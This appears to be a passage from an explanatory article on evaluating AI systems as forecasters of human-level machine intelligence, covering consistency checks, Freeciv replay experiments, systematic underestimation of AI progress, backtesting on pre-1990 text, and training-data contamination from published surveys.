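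Organisers can check part of this skill without waiting for any outcomes. They can ask a system for its overall HLMI forecast, then for its forecasts if some earlier milestone is reached and if it is not. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by the probability the system gives each case, should equal the overall forecast. If it does not, the system's forecasts are inconsistent.

It is harder to test whether an AI system understands what would cause an outcome. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. They can then compare the system's forecasts with the actual effects of the change, although a game is much simpler than the real world.

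AI forecasters may be especially bad at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten says that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it, citing the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. This may be because forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and adjust only slightly. Metaculus instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but it could make forecasts of a rapidly improving technology too low.

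The underestimates could also amount to a single error. If so, telling systems to expect faster progress might only make their next forecasts too high. The institute's staff said that asking a system to adopt the views of people with short timelines does not work well, because the system raises its probabilities on every question about AI without working out what those views imply for each one.

AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have scored their predictions over decades. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of recent events from a model and asking it to forecast them. Researchers could, for example, train a model only on text from before 1990 and score its forecasts for 2015. They would have to exclude documents that were edited later, and the model would have far less text to learn from than current ones.

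A current model's training data probably include the published surveys on HLMI timelines and the arguments about them. If the model gives 2047 as its date for HLMI, it may be repeating the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Counting its answer as another panelist's forecast would then count the researchers' opinion twice.
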